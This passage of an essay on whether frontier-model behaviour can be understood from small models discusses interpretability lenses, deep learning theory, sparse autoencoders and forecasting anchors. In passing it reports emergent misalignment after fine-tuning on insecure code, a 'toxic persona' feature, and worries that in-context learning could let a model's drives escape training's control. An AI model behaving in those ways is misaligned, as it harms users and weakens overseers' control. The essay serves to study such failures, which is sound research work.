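None of these variables is known to require a large model. OthelloGPT learned only one game. Vetter and colleagues found persona features in openly available models, and emergent misalignment occurs in models with half a billion parameters. The lens software also runs on networks much smaller than Claude. Neuronpedia added ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families to its *Jacobian Lens* page within days of the lens's release. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, applied the lens to GPT-2 Medium to measure the computing resources it needs. Running the lens on a model doesn't show that the model has a workspace, and the engineer doesn't claim otherwise.

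There are some signs that size matters. Swapping one concept for another succeeded less often in Haiku than in the larger Claude models. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about a concept while copying out an unrelated sentence, the concept generally appeared in the lens more often in the larger models. These are differences of degree among a few commercial models, which may also differ in their training.

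Testing a much smaller model for a workspace is difficult because the evidence depends on what the model can do. If it can't work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, there may be no "spider" for the lens to find, and its absence would mean only that the question was too hard. Researchers would need to give each model two-step questions that it can answer without writing out the intermediate step, then compare the J-space component with the rest of the activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did. They would also have to rule out the shortcut that Nanda suspects in Qwen. If the models that passed this check relied on the J-space to a similar extent whatever their size, the workspace would be a level of description for trained language models in general, not only large ones.

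## What follows for theory and for the direct study of frontier models?

The five readings of "irreducible" favour different kinds of research. A university group can study a persona feature in a small open model if the feature works the same way at every size, but if it works differently in the largest models, somebody has to examine one of those. Much of the published debate is about the more practical question of whether theory built from simple cases has been useful for large models so far.

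### What can a partial theory do?

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training changes a network, mostly in aggregate quantities, and predict average results rather than prove worst-case guarantees. They think the obstacle is the complexity of training, but they are optimistic because none of the process is hidden. Developers specify the architecture, data, objective and update rule, and they can record every weight and gradient.

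One objection is that the networks theorists understand are very primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a first-principles theory of language models will be hard and slow to build, but they argue that understanding the components helps long before anyone understands the whole. Their four examples of useful "local theories" are scaling laws, rules for adjusting hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training) to a model's size, methods based on the neural tangent kernel for tracing an output back to training examples, and theoretically motivated optimizers (update rules).

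The theory of the learning rate is short enough to sketch. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½Sw², where w is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. The gradient is Sw, so one step with learning rate η changes w to

(1 − ηS)·w.

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the curvature S is below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. At a curvature of 150, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance, while at 250 each step makes the distance 1.5 times as large. In real networks, the curvature tends to rise during training, but gradient descent with finite steps drifts towards regions of lower curvature. Theorists can now describe this drift by adding a penalty on curvature to an idealised version of training that moves continuously instead of in steps. They can then study the continuous version and mostly ignore the step size.

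That result covers gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. Developers train language models on random batches, usually with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Theorists have extended the result to random batches only in special cases. Simon and colleagues also list two related open problems: why adaptive optimizers do better than plain gradient descent on language models, and how curvature affects the features a network learns.

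Simon and colleagues' other examples are uneven too. Scaling laws began as measurements, and no theory yet predicts the exponents across realistic settings. The rules for transferring hyperparameters do come from a theory of extremely wide networks, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain how well the transfer works in practice.

They also argue from history that identifying the right basic objects can help applied scientists who will never derive their own subject from them. For instance, doctors use radiological tools that depend on electromagnetism, although nobody derives an illness from Maxwell's equations. Surya Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, similarly hopes that tools from the physics of complex systems will give insight into how large networks learn and compute, and he wants to combine those tools with neuroscience.

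### Have engineers gained anything?

*Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, describes their paper as more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment. The reviewer finds a stronger case in the paper that there will be some theory than that the theory will be useful or broad. By the reviewer's account, theorists have mainly explained facts that experiments had already established, and the one notable practical gain is hyperparameter scaling, as in maximal update parametrization (μP). The reviewer argues that even those scaling rules could have come from experiments or simple toy models, and reports hearing from deep learning engineers that academic theory of this kind hasn't helped them with language models.

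The reviewer doesn't name the engineers, so their testimony is hard to weigh. Some published evidence supports the other side. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did well with settings copied from a small model, and engineers at Cerebras spotted a numerical fault early because a loss curve departed from the path that theory partly explains.

Experiments could plausibly have found the scaling rules. For a simple network, μP multiplies each layer's learning rate by some power of the width. If engineers tried five powers (−1, −½, 0, ½ and 1) for each of three kinds of layer, they would have 125 rules to compare. Testing each rule at four widths and ten learning rates would take 5,000 runs, which is feasible with tiny networks. But μP also rescales the initial weights, and trying five powers for those as well would take 625,000 runs. Engineers would also first have to suspect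 that different layers need different rules.

The point about toy models is a better objection to elaborate mathematics than to theory. It hardly counts against learning mechanics, because Simon and colleagues include toy models among the field's methods. The derivation the reviewer has in mind uses multi-layer linear networks, one of the field's two main solvable models.

The reviewer's criticism of the theory's scope is harder to answer. Learning mechanics doesn't try to recover the algorithms that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Suppose two models have identical loss curves, but one has learned to recommend a certain company's products. A theory of the loss wouldn't distinguish them. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They point out that such questions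 are generally hard to treat mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people use deep learning for it. The team leaves these questions to interpretability researchers, whom it hopes to give precise definitions of terms such as "feature" and "circuit".

Some people doubt that the effort is worthwhile because AI systems may work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that human scientists will probably work with AI during a transitional period, and that a theory people can follow will make it easier for them to oversee AI. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest reply, largely because the reviewer doubts that current theory is useful. The reviewer became slightly more positive, at least about mean-field theories, after further discussion and reading more of the papers that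 Simon and colleagues cite.

### Does the difficulty lie in the data?

A commenter on the review argues instead that much of what needs explaining seems to come from the data, because theorists now have a fairly impressive account of learning but have had great trouble connecting it to frontier language models. The commenter compares this to neuroscience, where knowing how single neurons work helps researchers judge how much of the brain's complexity must lie in their larger organisation. The commenter also gives an example from physics, where behaving like a gas is a very general property, but the force that breaks a piece of metal can depend on details of that piece.

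As the commenter admits, no useful theory of data exists yet. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but there is no clear way to work this out from the loss functions of the three tasks.

The reviewer replies that theorists already had plenty of sophisticated mathematics in 2016, around the time researchers began to abandon it, so its failure to help now is not new evidence. A well-known result from 2016 had also shown that networks can easily fit random labels, from which they can't generalise, so any theory of generalisation has to take account of what the network is learning. But the learner matters as well, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of text. If a theory of learning has been useless in practice, the reviewer sees no reason to expect more from a theory of data.

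The commenter argues by elimination, which requires a nearly complete theory of learning. Simon and colleagues say the field doesn't have one, since it lacks a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear networks. But researchers can still test individual phenomena by changing the data and the training recipe separately. The damage from rounding a model's activations changed when researchers at Cohere altered weight decay or the number format. Emergent misalignment disappeared when researchers fine-tuned the same model on secure code instead of insecure code. Rounding damage depends heavily on the recipe and emergent misalignment on the data, so a single verdict for all of deep learning is probably a mistake.

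### Did toy models lead to tools in production?

In the same reply, the reviewer claims that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory. The reviewer's evidence is that at least one frontier laboratory uses in production variants of the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features. But the reviewer doesn't name the laboratory or the product, so others can't check this.

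If features overlap in real networks as they do in the toy model, a single neuron will respond to many unrelated features, and researchers will need a dictionary with more entries than the network has dimensions. They may still be able to identify the active features if there are only a few on a given token, say 50 out of 100,000. Sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

So the toy model gave researchers a reason to build the tool and to expect it to work, but part of the method is older. Neuroscientists were describing images as sums of a few dictionary elements in the 1990s. Published work supports a more modest version of the reviewer's claim. Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find the "toxic persona" feature, so a tool that came partly from a toy model has helped explain a behaviour of a large commercial model. This success doesn't confirm everything that researchers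 have concluded from the toy model, because a sparse dictionary could be useful even if superposition had nothing to do with scaling laws.

### What can extrapolation and thought experiments supply?

Theorists and builders of toy models start with simple systems and work up. Jacob Steinhardt asks instead how to anticipate systems that don't exist yet. His blog post *More Is Different for AI*, which introduces a 2022 series and helped bring Anderson's phrase into the debate about language models, describes two approaches to the risks of future AI. The Engineering approach starts with problems in existing systems and expects some of them to get worse. The Philosophy approach starts with very advanced systems and relies on thought experiments.

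The two approaches can disagree even about a problem that both take seriously, such as how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. Someone on the Philosophy side may regard a self-driving car's mistakes as temporary, because more data will fix them. People on that side worry more about tasks for which humans couldn't provide correct examples even in principle. Steinhardt, who came from the Engineering side, concludes that most machine learning researchers significantly underrate the Philosophy approach, that its supporters underrate data, and that neither approach is satisfactory alone.

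Steinhardt wants to forecast by extending current trends, but he expects larger models to keep showing emergent behaviour, meaning new kinds of behaviour that arrive with scale and that current trends don't predict. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* he therefore recommends comparing future systems with several reference classes, or "anchors". One anchor is current systems, which are a good starting point but miss emergent behaviour. Another is humans, who can do things that current models can't and so suggest which abilities may come next, although people who rely on this comparison may overestimate how much machines resemble humans. A third is an ideal optimizer, a system that pursues its objective perfectly. Asking what it would do can reveal problems that no existing model has.

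One of his thought experiments concerns learning within a conversation or task, without any change to the model's parameters. If future assistants worked for long periods and did most of their learning this way, training would have less control over their behaviour and their existing drives would have more influence. This shift could be sudden, because such learning is much faster than training. A researcher could reach this conclusion without having such an assistant to test, and could then look for early signs of the shift in current models.

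Thought experiments are weaker on details. Early ones involved a single AI system far ahead of all other technology, whereas Steinhardt expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. More recent ones use concepts such as "goals" that may not correspond neatly to anything in a network. People who reason about ideal optimizers also tend to underweight facts about real networks, such as that training is smooth and that networks often generalise in natural ways.

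*Anchor Weights for ML* assigns rough weights to these sources of evidence: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems such as brains and economies, 2 for thought experiments and 0.3 for humans. Suppose the first three suggest probabilities of 10%, 40% and 70% that a certain failure will occur. Their weighted average is (4 × 10 + 3 × 40 + 2 × 70)/9, or about 33%, compared with 10% from current systems alone. The weights are Steinhardt's judgement, and he would change them for different questions.

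Past forecasts from small models fit this division of labour fairly well. Researchers have successfully extrapolated loss and some training failures, which agrees with Steinhardt's view that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. Extrapolation could not have predicted the reversal on Hindsight Neglect, but someone who thought carefully about the test's examples might have suspected one.

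### Why study the frontier model itself?

Steinhardt expects that some important failures don't occur in any existing system and will emerge too quickly for anyone to wait for them safely. If he is right, developers need to examine each new frontier model closely, because such a failure could first appear there. Small models usually help only once researchers know what to reproduce. For example, researchers first saw narrow fine-tuning lead to broad misalignment in GPT-4o, and only then reproduced it in models with half a billion parameters.

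Some experiments also need a capable model. For instance, Anthropic's test for an unspoken intermediate step works only if the model can answer two-step questions. But even a thorough study of today's frontier model gives limited warning about its successor. That is why Steinhardt gives thought experiments some weight.

How much someone needs to explain about a frontier model depends on what they want to do with it. According to Simon and colleagues, interpretability researchers have recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. Pragmatists want results like steering a persona feature to reduce misaligned answers. This doesn't require a complete account of the model, so it could work even if the compression reading were true and no such account existed. But without an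 explanation, nobody knows in which situations the intervention will stop working.

### What is easier to learn from small models?

Cost is the most obvious reason to prefer small models. If a frontier model has a thousand times as many parameters as a small one and trains on a thousand times as much text, it costs about a million times as much to train. A team could train 1,000 small models for a thousandth of the price of the frontier model.

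Repeated runs also help researchers separate the effects of scale from chance. This matters especially because developers look for many behaviours in each model. If 100 behaviours each had a 5% chance of appearing, a typical model would show about five, and its developers might attribute all five to scale.

Small models also let researchers control the training data. Researchers can remove one kind of document, retrain and see what changes. With frontier models, they usually have to compare finished models that differ in size, data and post-training at once.

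But small models can have problems that large ones lack. Commenters on *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but which cause a network to make confident mistakes. One commenter mentions theoretical work that attributes this weakness to networks being much smaller than brains. Another thinks networks will need a fundamental change in design. If the first explanation is right, research on small networks would exaggerate how much this weakness matters for large ones.

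Even full access to a network does not guarantee that researchers will understand it. They still disagree, for example, about how OthelloGPT chooses its moves. This is a good reason to test interpretability methods on small networks first. If a method gives wrong answers when researchers can check everything, they shouldn't trust it on a model where they can check very little. But it doesn't justify postponing work on large models until someone has explained all the small ones, which may be harder to describe than the large ones.

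### What can outsiders examine?

The people who train a frontier model can inspect every part of the training, but most researchers can study a commercial model mainly by reading its answers, and sometimes by fine-tuning it, as the team that discovered emergent misalignment did with GPT-4o. This lets them check whether a behaviour is real and how it depends on the prompt, but they can't plot the behaviour against model size when the company keeps the size secret.

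Researchers can do much more with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can record activations, intervene on features and fine-tune the model however they like. Neel Nanda and his collaborators used this access to repeat some of Anthropic's workspace experiments. But the final weights don't include the training data or earlier checkpoints, so outsiders may be unable to find out when a behaviour appeared or which documents caused it. Models developed in the open, such as Marin's, are better suited to that kind of research, though they aren't substitutes for a frontier model.

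Evaluators working inside a frontier laboratory could, with the company's permission, examine checkpoints, activations and training data that the public never sees. They could then test claims about causes as well as behaviour. But they couldn't tell how much of a result was due to chance unless the company paid for another training run.

### Which research suits which claim?

Each reading, if true, would support a different use of frontier models. There are tests that could undermine each reading, and several of them need only small models.

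| Reading | Research to favour if it is true | Research that could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Screening every new frontier model for unexpected behaviour | Ordinary small models, trained with many seeds and scored continuously |
| Reproduction | Experiments on the large model and its checkpoints; proofs of a minimum size | Small models designed to include the suspected ingredient |
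| Prediction | Repeated tests during the large model's training; thought experiments about what might appear | Forecasts registered before the large model's results exist |
| Explanation | Interpretability research on the large model, aimed at finding new variables | A mechanism found in small models and confirmed by intervening in the large one |
| Compression | Extensive testing, monitoring and targeted fixes | A short description that predicts the behaviour in new situations |

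In a hypothetical case, a laboratory reports that its newest model detects when someone has secretly rewritten one of its earlier answers in a conversation. The model mentions the change in 30 of 100 trials, and an older, smaller model never does.

Researchers should test the new model first, because this takes no training and the company may withdraw or update the model. They need to run the same conversations without rewriting. If complaints also appear in 25 of those 100 trials, there is little left to explain. They should also compare rewritten answers that contain mistakes with correct ones, since the model may only be reacting to errors.

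If the effect survives, the next step is to rescore the older model, because zero successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. A better test is to show each model five of its earlier answers, one of them rewritten, and measure the probability it assigns to the rewritten one. If three models of increasing size gave probabilities of 22%, 27% and 35%, where guessing would give 20%, the ability would have been developing gradually and the original scoring would have hidden it. The claim that small models lack the ability would then be much weaker, and researchers could start to forecast its growth.

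The laboratory can then test its saved checkpoints, including one from before post-training. If the ability appears only after post-training, that stage is the suspected cause. Outsiders can put small open models through similar post-training and train a control group on the same question format, but with randomly chosen answers marked as rewritten. If the first group succeeds on new conversations and the control group doesn't, small models can reproduce the behaviour.

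This would not show that large and small models detect the change in the same way. Suppose the small models turn out to rely on surprise, because the rewritten answer contains words they would have been unlikely to produce. Researchers can test whether the frontier model does the same by replacing one of its earlier answers with another that it produced for the same question, which should be no more surprising than the original. If the frontier model also relies on surprise, it should report changes no more often than it does in untouched conversations. If it still detects them, it must be using some other information, and it would then be worth examining its activations for a variable that the small models lack.

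Finally, researchers can use what they have learned to forecast the success rate of the laboratory's next model and register the forecast before that model finishes training. If the behaviour were dangerous, the laboratory would have to restrict or monitor the current model as soon as the first set of trials confirmed the effect, without waiting for later experiments to explain it.
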